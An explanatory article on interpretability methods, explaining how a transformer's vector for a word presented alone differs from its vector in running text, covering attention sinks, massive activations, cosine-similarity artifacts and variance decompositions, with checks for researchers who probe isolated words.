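# Probing Language Models with Isolated Words, and How the Results Differ in Natural Text

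## How a language model represents a word

A large language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary, a word or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. To do this, it turns each token in the text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and changes that vector layer by layer. Interpretability researchers study what these vectors contain, often starting with single words. They give the model the word "bank" with no surrounding text, record the vector, and look in it for properties such as pleasantness or concreteness. But models are trained and used on running text, where the vector for a word (the in-context representation) may differ from the vector for the same word alone (the isolated representation).

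Older systems such as word2vec, a method from 2013, store one fixed vector per word, whatever the sentence. *From Word to Sense Embeddings* (Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2018) points out that because "mouse" has one vector for both the rodent and the computer device, training pulls the unrelated words "rat" and "screen" towards each other. Today's language models use an architecture called the transformer, which computes a new vector for every occurrence of a word.

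### One word's path through a transformer

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list. BERT, an influential model from 2018, uses a list of 30,000 tokens, and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa uses 250,000. A common word like "bank" is usually one token, while a rare word may take several.

The model then looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers per token. The row for "bank" is the same in a loan contract, in a poem and alone. The row doesn't encode the token's position in the text, so models supply that separately. Earlier models add a position vector to the row. Most current models introduce position later, inside the attention step, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*.

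Attention is the step in which a token's vector takes in information from other tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, break it down as follows. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", it compares the query of "bank" with the key of every token that "bank" can see, including its own, by taking dot products. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The model averages the values with those weights and passes the result through one more matrix:

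attention output for token i = Σ (weight of token j for token i) × (value of token j) × (output matrix)

A layer runs many such computations side by side, each with its own matrices, and each one is called an attention head.

After attention, a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. The surrounding text therefore affects the vector of "bank" only through attention.

Both steps add their outputs to the vector rather than overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

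A compact notation helps here, adapted from one that Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) use in *Where meaning lives*. Let h(w, c, l) be the vector for word w in context c after layer l. Then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

h(w, c, l) = h(w, c, l − 1) + attention output + feed-forward output

The isolated representation is h(w, ∅, l), where ∅ is the empty context. At layer 0, before any attention, h(w, c, 0) is the word's row in the embedding table, so the isolated and in-context vectors are equal (apart from the position vector in older models). They diverge only as attention adds information from other tokens.

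Words split into several tokens complicate the notation, because the model has a vector for each token but none for the whole word. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) presents evidence that early layers join the tokens into a word-level vector, a process called detokenization. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed that this is the first of four stages in a model's processing. In their models, which had at most 6.9 billion parameters, early attention went disproportionately to the few tokens just before the current one, and deleting the first layer ruined the predictions. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced the joining of English words in Llama2-7B, a 2023 model, to a single early layer. There, attention carries a signal forward from the earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network combines it with the embedding already in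 place. Tikhomirova and Wulff average the vectors of all the tokens in a word. This is convenient, but it mixes the joined vector with those of earlier tokens, which were computed without access to the rest of the word.

### Encoders and decoders

Which tokens can affect the vector for "bank" depends on the type of model. An encoder such as BERT learns by filling in missing words, and its attention covers the whole text on both sides of a word. A decoder, the type behind GPT and nearly all chat models, learns to predict the next token, and its attention reaches only backwards, so the vector at a word depends on that word and the preceding context (*Everyone Was Right*, 2026).

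| Text | What a decoder's vector for "bank" can draw on besides "bank" | What an encoder's vector can draw on besides "bank" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| bank | nothing | nothing |
| The bank was steep | The | The, was, steep |
| The bank was closed | The | The, was, closed |
| Beside the pond, on the bank | Beside the pond, on the | Beside the pond, on the |

(The table ignores the special tokens that many models place at the start or end of a text.)

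A decoder gives "bank" the same vector in the second and third rows, although the full sentences make its meaning clear to a human reader. The words that clarify the meaning come after "bank", so they affect only the vectors of later tokens. A study that reads a decoder's vector at the word itself in natural sentences therefore captures only the context before the word. The isolated vector is also the vector of that token in any text that starts with it, so it is a real but unusual case of an in-context vector.

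### Tools for reading the vectors

The simplest way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note that in many models two randomly chosen words have a cosine close to 1, partly because a few dimensions with very large values dominate the calculation. A similarity of 0.9 between isolated and in-context "bank" therefore means little unless it is compared with the figure for unrelated words. Standardizing each dimension before computing the cosine removes much of the problem.

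A linear probe tests whether a property can be predicted from the vectors. The researcher collects vectors with known labels, such as those of words that people have rated for pleasantness, fits one weight per dimension so that the weighted sum predicts the label, and tests the prediction on held-out words. A good fit can be misleading, because a plain regression with more weights than examples can fit any labels. Tikhomirova and Wulff faced this risk, since they fitted their probes on random subsets of 4,000 words and some of their models have vectors of 5,120 numbers. They used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and repeated every fit with the ratings shuffled among the words. They report the difference in R² between the real and shuffled fits, where an R² of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 is the score for always guessing the mean. The shuffled fits scored between −0.58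 and −0.01 on held-out words.

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the model's representation contains information about a property. Zhang and colleagues stress that high accuracy does not imply that the model uses the property. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a review of work on BERT, repeats an older warning that a probe's failure to find a pattern does not prove the pattern is absent.

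The weights of a linear probe form a vector that points in the direction along which the property appears to vary. Because all layers share one residual stream, a direction found at one layer may also be meaningful at others, an idea that *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) relies on. Researchers can test whether a direction affects the output by steering, which means changing the model's internal state while it runs, often by adding a multiple of the direction to the residual stream. If adding a "pleasantness" direction makes the text more cheerful, the direction has some causal influence, at least in the contexts tried.

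The usual score for yes-or-no properties is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Busigin and Pinter's probe for whether detokenization has succeeded reaches 0.94 to 0.97, depending on how much context the model has. AUROC depends only on how the examples are ranked. If moving from isolated words to full text raises every score by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, but a cutoff chosen on the isolated words will flag too many cases.

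Unlike all of these tools, a sparse autoencoder does not need the researcher to name the property in advance. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. An encoder computes activations a = σ(xW + b), where σ is a simple nonlinear function, and a decoder rebuilds x from a. Training minimizes the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total size of the activations, which keeps most of them at zero. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the vector has dimensions. It is this large because models appear to represent more features in a vector than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. This is called superposition. Each dictionary entry is a candidate feature, which researchers name afterwards by looking at the texts that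 activate it.

### Why researchers use single words

Control is one reason. If a probe finds unpleasantness in the vector for "knife" in a crime report, the signal may come from "knife" or from the blood two words earlier. With "knife" and "spoon" alone, the difference between the vectors has to come from the words. (It may still come from the wrong property of the words, such as how common they are.)

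Probing with single words also takes little compute. Tikhomirova and Wulff used 9,966 words. Presenting each word alone takes 9,966 very short runs per model, while presenting each in 50 natural sentences, as they also did, takes 498,300 longer runs.

Perhaps the strongest reason to probe isolated words is that the labels already exist. Psychologists have spent decades asking people to rate single words. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) uses the Glasgow norms, which rate 5,553 English words for valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal, concreteness and other qualities, and the Lancaster norms, which rate 39,707 words for their links to touch, hearing, smell and other senses. *Machine individuality* (2026) describes a set of concreteness ratings for 37,056 words, each rated by at least 25 people. Comparable ratings for words in context would need a new judgment for every sentence.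 The existing ratings seem a natural match for isolated vectors because the raters had no sentence either, but a rater who sees "bank" still has to think of a particular kind of bank, so the average rating blends whatever senses came to people's minds.

### Why a result may not carry over

Suppose a researcher fits a probe on isolated words to predict how closely each one relates to money. "Bank", "loan" and "salary" score high, and "pond" and "moss" score low. But when the researcher runs the probe on natural text, the scores for "bank" no longer make sense. This could happen for three reasons, each with a different remedy.

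The lone word may have been an abnormal input. Each attention head's weights must add up to 1, so when "bank" is the only token, every head must put all its weight on "bank", or on a start marker if the model uses one. That rarely happens in ordinary text. The first token of an input also tends to draw heavy attention whatever it is, an effect called an "attention sink". A probe fitted in these conditions may have learned oddities of the first position along with anything about money. The researcher could address this by putting neutral text before the word, such as the question "What is the meaning of the word bank?", which Tikhomirova and Wulff use as a template. The question gives almost no information about which bank is meant, so if the probe works when fitted on words in this template, the bare input probably caused the earlier failure.

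The context may also supply information that the word lacks. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of someone who walks along a pond and notices trees along the bank. "Pond" comes first, so even a decoder can use it, and the money score for "bank" should fall. The probe is working properly here, but it is wrong to assume that the lone word's score indicates what the word will mean in use. The effect of context can be large. In a plot of BERT's vectors for "die" in many sentences, which Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the verb, the singular of "dice" and the German article form separate clusters. A neutral template can't supply the missing information, because it comes from the particular sentence.

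A direction that tracks money in isolated words may track a different property in running text. Among isolated words, those about money may also be the ones typical of official prose, and a probe cannot separate the two properties if they always occur together in its data. In running text, one can appear without the other. A token's vector there also holds information about the surrounding text, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that the residual stream often reserves some capacity for information about other tokens. Scores along the supposed money direction might then rise for every word of a council report, including "bank" in a passage on river erosion, even though the model has the right sense of the word. The scores would look orderly but be wrongly labeled as money. To catch this, a researcher has to test the probe on text where only one of the two properties is present, and fit a second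 probe on in-context vectors. If the second probe detects money correctly where the first fails, the model does represent the property in text, along a direction that the isolated words did not reveal.

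## What happens when a word is fed to a model alone

When a researcher gives a decoder the single token "bank", with no start token before it, every attention head has to put its full weight on that token. The queries and keys therefore have no effect, and the attention formula shrinks to

attention output for "bank" = Σ over heads of (value of "bank") × (output matrix)

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that computing the value is also a matrix multiplication, so the whole attention step applies the same linear map whatever the word or prompt. Lee (2025) explains in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* that other tokens never update the first token, which changes only through residual connections and feed-forward layers. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) treat the first token's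 vector at any layer as the output of an ordinary feed-forward network applied to its embedding row.

The isolated representation of a one-token word is thus a fixed function of its row in the embedding table. The layers can make the content of that row easier to read and add associations stored in the weights, but the heads that would relate "bank" to other words have no other words to attend to. First tokens behave oddly, so there are many findings about them in long texts, and these apply directly to isolated words because "bank" gets the same vector alone as when it opens a long article.

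### A sudden jump in size

In many decoders, a few dimensions of the first token's vector reach values hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal, which researchers call massive activations. Sun and colleagues traced them in Llama and Qwen, two families of openly released models. The large values appear at one or two early blocks (a block is either the attention half or the feed-forward half of a layer). They persist through the middle of the network because the blocks there add amounts 100 to 1,000 times too small to cancel them. They mostly vanish near the end, when late blocks add similar values of opposite sign.

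The choice of word has little effect on whether massive activations appear. Sun and colleagues tested seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, placing the tokens of each model's vocabulary in first position. In each model, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations there, but the same tokens rarely did so at later positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training.

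In Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, the jump works as follows. The fixed linear map pushes the vectors of first tokens towards a particular direction s. An early feed-forward block responds to that direction, and its output in an affected dimension k is approximately

output in dimension k ≈ λₖ × (s · h)²

where h is the normalized input and λₖ is a constant that is very large for a few dimensions. Nearly the same s governs all of these dimensions, so they jump together and in almost fixed proportions. The size of the jump can differ between words, but its direction hardly can. Before this block, the vectors of different first tokens in Llama 2 7B point in different directions. After it, their cosines approach 1.

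Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, studied the same jump in Qwen3-4B. This model has no start token, so the first token is an ordinary piece of text and the effect can't come from a special embedding. The jump happens at layer 7. In each layer, a normalization step before the feed-forward network rescales the vector to a standard size and then multiplies each dimension by a learned factor. Before layer 7, this step treats the first token much like the others. At layer 7, the first token's vector is concentrated in the dimensions with the largest factors, so it comes out much longer than the other tokens' vectors, and the feed-forward network then amplifies it further.

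Shi and colleagues removed each component in turn to separate their contributions. Without the feed-forward network, large values still appeared in the intermediate layers but faded in deeper ones. Without the normalization step, they lasted through the network but were much smaller. The feed-forward weights seem to be mainly responsible for the large values, and normalization seems to control their scale.

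After layer 7, the first token's vector pointed almost the same way across inputs that included mathematics problems, commonsense questions and open-ended text, and ranged from about 10 tokens to over 1,000. Neither the length nor the subject of the later text can affect the first token's vector, so only the choice of first token could have made a difference. Sun and colleagues tested whole vocabularies, which is better evidence that the jump happens for nearly any word, although they counted massive activations and did not compare their directions.

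The layer at which the first token's vector becomes very long varies between models. Shi and colleagues place this jump at layer 2 in Mistral-7B, 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and 7 in Qwen3-8B, and Sun and colleagues give the same layer for Qwen3-8B. Reports on the Llama 3 family differ more. Gu and colleagues saw very long first-token vectors from layer 2 of Llama 3 8B, while Shi and colleagues place the jump in Llama 3.1 8B at layer 6.

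Some designs largely avoid the jump in activations. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models, the largest activation in the standard design was 3,818. An extra normalization step at the end of each block cut this to 520, and a gate that scales attention outputs according to the current vector cut it to about 200, with no loss in prediction quality. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, dates systematic work on such redesigns from 2025. A recent model may therefore not show the jump at all, though a word fed to it alone can still attend only to itself.

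### What the jump does to an isolated word

In running text, the enlarged first token serves as an attention sink. A head has to put its attention weight somewhere, even when no earlier token is relevant. Every position can attend to the first token, and doing so changes a token very little because the first token's value vectors are small, at least in the Llama 3 8B model that Gu and colleagues measured. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that is active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token.

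Although the studies did not test it, their results suggest that a lone "bank" gets the vector of an attention sink in a model that shows the jump and runs without a start token, even though there are no later tokens to use it. In the middle layers, this vector would consist of a very large part shared by nearly all words and a much smaller part specific to "bank".

Normalization makes the problem worse, because each block receives a rescaled copy of the vector in which the shared part takes up almost all the available length. The blocks after the jump therefore get nearly the same input for "bank" as for "moss", and should produce nearly the same output. If so, most of the word-specific content at layer 20 of Qwen3-4B was already there at layer 7. A probe may still find that content at layer 20, but we would learn little from this about what layers 8 to 20 do with "bank" in a sentence.

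### Repeating the word does not supply context

Repeating the word to make the input more normal doesn't change its vector in most current decoders. If the input is "bank bank bank" with no start token, the second "bank" attends to two identical values, and any weighted average of identical values is that same value. The same is true at every layer, so all three tokens get the vector that "bank" gets alone. Gu and colleagues prove this for models that introduce position only inside the attention scores. It does not hold for GPT-2 (2019), which adds a position vector to each embedding.

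In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) show that repeating a token many times can cancel the effect of earlier context. They prove that if a fixed prefix comes before n copies of a token, the last copy's vector approaches that of the token alone as n grows. When they checked this in Llama 2, the first attention layer's output for a lone token was close to its output after a start token, a short prefix and 500 copies of the word.

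Yona and colleagues also explain how Llama 2 detects a first token. In the first layer, attention heads make each token attend more to other tokens than to itself. A first token can attend only to itself, and the result marks it as first. A few neurons in the next layer then enlarge its vector. A long run of copies of one token produces the same mark. When Yona and colleagues switched those neurons off, the vectors of both the start token and the repeated tokens shrank.

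This circuit is not universal. The number of copies needed to trigger it ranged from 450 in Llama 1 to 4,000 in a Llama 3 model, and some tokens in Llama 2, such as "dust", did not trigger it when repeated. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces that model's sink to different parts, including how the first feed-forward layer processes the position vector, and notes that other models have sinks without these parts.

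### Start tokens

Many models place a special start token before every text, so that token comes first and becomes the sink, and the word comes second. According to *BOS Summary* (2026), later tokens attend to the start token repeatedly even though its vector does not depend on the prompt. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B went to the start token.

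A model should process a lone word much more normally when the word follows a start token, since tokens rarely develop massive activations at later positions. The word can split its attention between itself and the sink, as tokens in ordinary text often do. But the start token is always the same, so the word's vector is still a fixed function of its embedding row and reflects no more context than it would without the start token.

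Whether a model needs a start token depends on how it was trained. Barbero and colleagues trained small models of about 120 million parameters in several ways and ran each on text with and without the token. The table shows the share of attention heads that put more than 0.3 of their attention, on average, on the first token, followed by the prediction loss.

| Training | Run with a start token | Run without it |
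| --- | --- | --- |
| No start token | 65.10%, loss 2.69 | 65.15%, loss 2.70 |
| Start token before each document, attention kept within documents | 83.33%, loss 2.67 | 50.24%, loss 2.68 |
| Start token always in first position | 90.84%, loss 2.69 | 0.05%, loss 7.56 |

In the first two setups, an ordinary first token becomes the sink and the model predicts as well as before. In the last, the sink disappears and the model predicts much worse. A loss of 2.69 corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 15, and a loss of 7.56 to about 1 in 1,900.

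If a model of the last kind is run without its start token, an isolated word would be a poor stimulus because the model no longer works properly, even though the word probably doesn't get the usual sink vector. These models are small, and a large one might be less affected, but a researcher can measure the loss in a few minutes.

When the tokenizer splits a word and there is no start token, only the word's first piece is in first position. The last piece can attend to it and take part in detokenization, the joining that Busigin and Pinter traced. Averaging the pieces' vectors would then mix one enormous vector with one or more ordinary ones. One-token words would have the full shared part, two-token words about half of it and three-token words about a third. A probe could use that difference to tell rare words from common ones, and the result might be mistaken for a finding about meaning.

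### BERT's markers

An encoder such as BERT puts the word between two markers, CLS at the start and SEP at the end. The word is never alone or in first position, so no attention head has to attend only to that word. BERT also has attention sinks, but they fall mainly on the markers. Su and colleagues report that heads in the early layers often attend to CLS, those in the middle layers to SEP, and those in the deep layers to punctuation such as full stops.

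When BERT is given a lone word, the input still has both markers, [CLS] and [SEP], but no full stop, so some deep attention heads lack the token they usually attend to. This departs less from normal text than giving a decoder a lone word without a start token. The vectors of BERT's markers also depend on the word, while a decoder's start token has the same vector whatever follows it. Results on isolated words in BERT are therefore weak evidence about isolated words in a decoder.

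### Why cosine fails where a probe may succeed

Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that a model's middle-layer vectors for two unrelated words are

h(bank) = c + a and h(moss) = c + b

where the shared part c has length 1,000, the word-specific parts a and b each have length 20, and all three are at right angles. The dot product of the two vectors is 1,000² = 1,000,000, and each has a squared length of 1,000² + 20² = 1,000,400, so

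cosine = 1,000,000 / 1,000,400 ≈ 0.9996

If the word-specific part of "loan" has a cosine of 0.8 with that of "bank", the dot product of the full vectors rises by 0.8 × 20 × 20 = 320, and their cosine rises to 0.99992. The cosines for a closely related pair and an unrelated pair therefore differ only in the fourth decimal place. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, both round to 1.

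Subtracting the mean can restore the difference. When the mean is taken over thousands of varied words, the word-specific parts largely cancel, so the mean is close to c. Subtracting it leaves roughly a and b, with a cosine near 0 for "bank" and "moss" and near 0.8 for "bank" and "loan". The mean has to come from many words, because subtracting the mean of only two leaves exactly opposite vectors, with a cosine of −1 whatever the words are.

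Subtracting the average may not be enough, because the size of the shared part can vary. If it is 1,050 for both "bank" and "moss" but 1,000 on average, each keeps a leftover of 50 along c after the subtraction, and their cosine is 2,500 / 2,900 ≈ 0.86. The two words look closely related only because their shared parts are larger than average by the same amount. Removing the component along c from every vector solves this, but it also removes any word-specific information in that direction.

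In principle, a linear probe needs no such correction. Its score for "bank" is w · c + w · a plus a constant, where w is the vector of weights, c is the part shared by all words, and a is the part specific to "bank". If c is constant, w · c is the same for every word, so the fitted constant absorbs it and the probe can work on a alone. But preprocessing can make the word-specific parts harder to read. If the researcher first scales every vector to length 1, these parts shrink from 20 to about 0.02, and a ridge penalty set for ordinary vectors may suppress the large weights needed to read them.

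*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) provides direct evidence that a word's identity survives in at least one model. Słowikowski and Majewski reconstructed ten-token texts from GPT-2's last-layer vectors, with no special tokens in the input. Their best setting recovered 97.5% of the texts exactly, and the search converged fastest for the first token. However, the massive activations may already have disappeared by the last layer, and the method used the model itself to search for an input that reproduces the vector. The result shows that the vectors contain enough information to identify the words, but not that a linear probe can read pleasantness or concreteness from them.

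### Checks before trusting an isolated vector

Most of these problems are easy to detect. An experimenter working with a decoder should run the following checks before interpreting any probe.

- Print the token numbers that actually enter the model, to see whether the software added a start token. Then compare the loss on ordinary text with and without one, and keep the token if removing it makes the loss jump.
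- Plot the length of the vector at every layer, for the same words alone and in the middle of sentences. A sudden gap between the two curves locates the jump in that model.
- Compute the cosine between random pairs of unrelated words at each layer, in 32-bit arithmetic, before and after removing the mean and the shared direction. Estimate both on words that the probe will not be tested on.
- Make this correction on the recorded vectors and leave the running model alone. When Shi and colleagues zeroed the largest dimensions of the first token inside Qwen3-4B, its score on a science quiz fell from 87% to 29%.
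- Fit the same probe to the embedding rows. If it does as well there, the later layers have added nothing that the probe can use.
- Analyze one-token and split words separately, and for split words read the last piece.
- Repeat the experiment with a start token or a short neutral phrase before the word. If the results change, the first position was responsible for part of them.

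## How context enters a word's vector, layer by layer

Attention adds information from the surrounding text to the vector for "bank". Two published estimates of how much of the resulting vector still comes from the word differ, but both can be right because they measure different things. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) reported that a fixed vector explains less than 5% of the variance in a word's in-context vectors. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) attributes 19% to 38% of the variance between tokens to the word.

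### Self-similarity and explainable variance

Ethayarajh compared BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, a 2018 model that is not a transformer, on sentences in which the same words recur. One measure, self-similarity, is the average cosine between a word's vectors in different contexts:

self-similarity of w at layer l = average of cos(h(w, c, l), h(w, c′, l)) over all pairs of different contexts c and c′

A value of 1 means context doesn't change the vector's direction. Since unrelated words can also have high cosines, Ethayarajh subtracts the average cosine between randomly chosen words at the same layer. If uses of "bank" have an average cosine of 0.95 but random words average 0.99, the adjusted value is −0.04, and context has changed "bank" a great deal.

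Adjusted self-similarity fell with depth in all three models and was close to 0 in GPT-2's last layer. Words like "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest values. These words don't have many senses, so Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of a word's contexts affects its vectors more than the number of its meanings does.

Maximum explainable variance is the measure behind the 5% figure. To compute it, Ethayarajh puts all the vectors for one word into a matrix and finds its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which give the spread along successive perpendicular directions, largest first. Then

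maximum explainable variance = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

Ethayarajh measures how much of the variance in a word's in-context vectors lies along the single direction that captures the most of it, and treats this share as an upper limit on how well one fixed vector could replace them all. After subtracting the same quantity for random words, the average share was below 5% in every layer of every model.

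### A few dimensions distort the cosines

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that the self-similarity results depend heavily on a handful of outlier dimensions. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate how much each dimension contributes:

contribution of dimension i = uᵢ × vᵢ / (length of u × length of v)

In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 dimensions supply 97% of the average cosine between random tokens. In XLNet, another model from 2019, a single dimension supplies more than 99% in the second-to-last layer. The values in these dimensions depend strongly on whether a token is first in the input or is a full stop. Setting them to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 or XLNet, so the cosines mostly reflected numbers that had little to do with the models' output. (This test covered only the last four layers. As the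 previous section described, zeroing the first token's largest dimensions inside Qwen3-4B does serious damage.)

Timkey and van Schijndel then repeated the self-similarity measurement with the five most dominant dimensions removed. In every layer, including GPT-2's last, the average cosine between random tokens was at most 0.25, and uses of the same word were clearly more alike than random words. The apparent loss of the word in GPT-2's final layer was therefore mostly an artifact of those five dimensions.

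They recommend correcting this by standardizing each dimension, z = (x − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over many tokens. In GPT-2's last layer, subtracting the mean alone isn't enough, because the outlier dimensions also vary enormously from token to token. After standardization, cosines in late layers matched human ratings of word similarity about as well as cosines in middle layers did.

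In more recent decoders, token vectors may be most similar at a different depth. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) summarizes later findings that the average cosine similarity between tokens in decoders peaks in the middle layers, and that this is caused by massive activations.

### Splitting a vector into word, class and context

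In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues measured the word's share more directly. They collected English words that occur both as nouns and as verbs, such as "walk", and averaged each word's vectors separately for the two classes. They then split each average into four parts:

average vector of word i in class c = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the overall mean, α(i) is what the word adds in both classes, and β(c) is what the class adds for all words. The interaction γ(i, c) is whatever is left, such as anything particular to "walk" as a verb. A single occurrence also has a remainder that comes from its context.

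Suppose there were only two words and the vectors had only one dimension, with these invented averages:

| | Noun | Verb | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| walk | 17 | 11 | 14 |
| run | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Average | 11 | 9 | 10 |

The overall mean is 10. "Walk" averages 14, so its word part is +4, and verbs average 9, so their class part is −1. Adding both parts to the mean gives a prediction of 10 + 4 − 1 = 13 for "walk" as a verb. The actual average for "walk" as a verb is 11, so the interaction is −2. If the vector for "walk" in "They walk home" is 16, the context remainder is +5.

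We can also calculate shares of variance from the same numbers. The word parts are all +4 or −4, so their average square is 16. The average square is 1 for the class parts and 4 for the interactions. If the squared context remainders average 39, the total is 60, and the shares are about 27% for the word, 2% for the class, 7% for the interaction and 65% for context.

Houghton and colleagues did this for real vectors at the deepest layer of six small decoders. Three are BabyLM models, which learned from about 100 million words of the kind of language available to children. The other three are Pythia models, which learned from about 300 billion tokens. These are their results for 78 words that serve as both noun and verb, with the context share worked out as the remainder:

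| Model | Word | Class | Interaction | Context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BabyLM 125M | 36.3% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 56.4% |
| BabyLM 350M | 31.2% | 2.5% | 4.7% | 61.6% |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 25.8% | 1.5% | 3.2% | 69.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 22.4% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 67.6% |
| Pythia 410M | 20.3% | 3.0% | 7.6% | 69.1% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 18.8% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 72.0% |

They also compared 49 nouns as subjects and as objects. Across both comparisons, the word accounts for 19% to 38%, the class for 1% to 3%, the interaction for 2% to 8%, and context for the remaining 56% to 72%. The word's share is smaller in larger models, though results from models of this size can't show whether the trend continues in much larger ones.

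The last column understates the role of context. "Walk" is the same string as a noun and as a verb, so a decoder can distinguish the two only from the preceding words ("the walk", "they walk"). The class part and the interaction therefore depend on context too, and everything except the word's own share, 62% to 81%, is unavailable when the word appears alone. The context remainder includes anything that differs between two uses of "walk" as a verb, such as the topic and information for predicting the next word. Much of this may be unrelated to what "walk" means.

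The class part and the interaction both grow with depth. The interaction makes up less than 1% of the combined word, class and interaction parts at layer 0, and between 5% and 24% at the deepest layer. Houghton and colleagues tested whether the interaction was just general information about the preceding text by trying to predict it from the previous token's vector. That vector explained only 8% to 21% of the interaction at the deepest layer, so most of the interaction arises when the model combines the word with its context.

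The interaction is small, but it matters for probing because a single "verb" direction for all words would miss it. Houghton and colleagues removed both the word part and the shared noun–verb direction from Pythia 1.4B's vectors, then fitted a separate probe for each word. The probes could still distinguish a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 94% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

Outlier dimensions don't explain these results. Houghton and colleagues divided each dimension by its standard deviation first, and leaving out that step hardly changed the size of the interaction. The choice of words probably matters more, since words that serve as both noun and verb may depend on context more than a word like "moss" does.

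### Why 5% and 19–38% do not conflict

Ethayarajh's 5% describes differences between uses of one word, and the 19% to 38% between uses of many words. Suppose, again in one dimension, two uses of "bank" have the values 9 and 11, and two uses of "moss" have −9 and −11. The variance of all four values is 101, and the word accounts for 100 of it. Among the uses of "bank" alone, the word accounts for none of the variance, since it is the same both times.

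Maximum explainable variance measures how far the differences between uses of "bank" fall along one line. In a space with hundreds of dimensions they mostly don't, because different contexts push the vector in many directions. This is evidence, as Ethayarajh concluded, that a model doesn't just pick one of a few stored senses. This result does not show that the word makes up only 5% of the vector.

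The published numbers support this reading. If a calculation doesn't subtract the word's average vector, the maximum explainable variance of vectors of similar length can't be much lower than their average cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine of at least 0.15 between random tokens in every BERT layer above the embeddings, and uses of the same word are more alike than that. Yet Ethayarajh reports a maximum explainable variance of less than 5% for BERT, even before subtracting the random-word baseline. The calculation must therefore have subtracted the word's average vector, which is the part a fixed vector captures best.

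For isolated words, the 19% to 38% figure is more useful. No fixed vector predicts a word's in-context vectors with less squared error than their average, so the word's share is also the most that an isolated vector could explain in these models. The next section covers how close isolated vectors come to that average.

### How far back the context comes from

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tested which parts of the context matter at each layer. They took passages from the Pile, a large text collection, and recorded a token's vector after every layer. They then cut the passage down to the last few tokens and recorded the vector again. They subtracted the mean vector over all tokens from each and took the cosine between the results. They used the squared cosine as a rough estimate of the share of information the two vectors have in common, so a cosine of 0.9 means about 81%.

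When they kept five tokens, the two vectors were much more alike in early layers than in later ones. Their similarity fell gradually between layers 0 and 10, leveled off, and rose again at the last layer. The team guesses that it rose there because predicting the next token often requires only the nearby text. Even in early layers the cosine similarity was below 1, and keeping ten tokens usually didn't bring it close to 1 either, so early layers use mostly nearby text but also some text from farther away.

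The isolated vector starts to differ from the in-context one almost immediately, and nearby words cause much of the early difference. To test this, the team kept only the current token and a start token, which gives the token's isolated representation, and compared the result with keeping five tokens. Even just after the first layer, the five-token vector was much closer to the full-context vector than the isolated one was. This ruled out the possibility that early vectors are similar whatever the researcher deletes, because each layer changes them only slightly.

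The averages hide large differences between kinds of token. After the first layer, with ten tokens kept, words and word fragments made of letters had almost the same vectors as in the full text. The vectors of common words such as "the" and "of" changed more, and those of punctuation changed the most. This fits Ethayarajh's finding that such common words have some of the most context-dependent vectors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has to combine a word fragment with its neighbors before distant text is useful, while the meaning of "the" is clear from the start. They also point out that full stops and line breaks near the start of a text sometimes act as attention sinks, so cutting the text may turn ordinary punctuation into a sink or the reverse.

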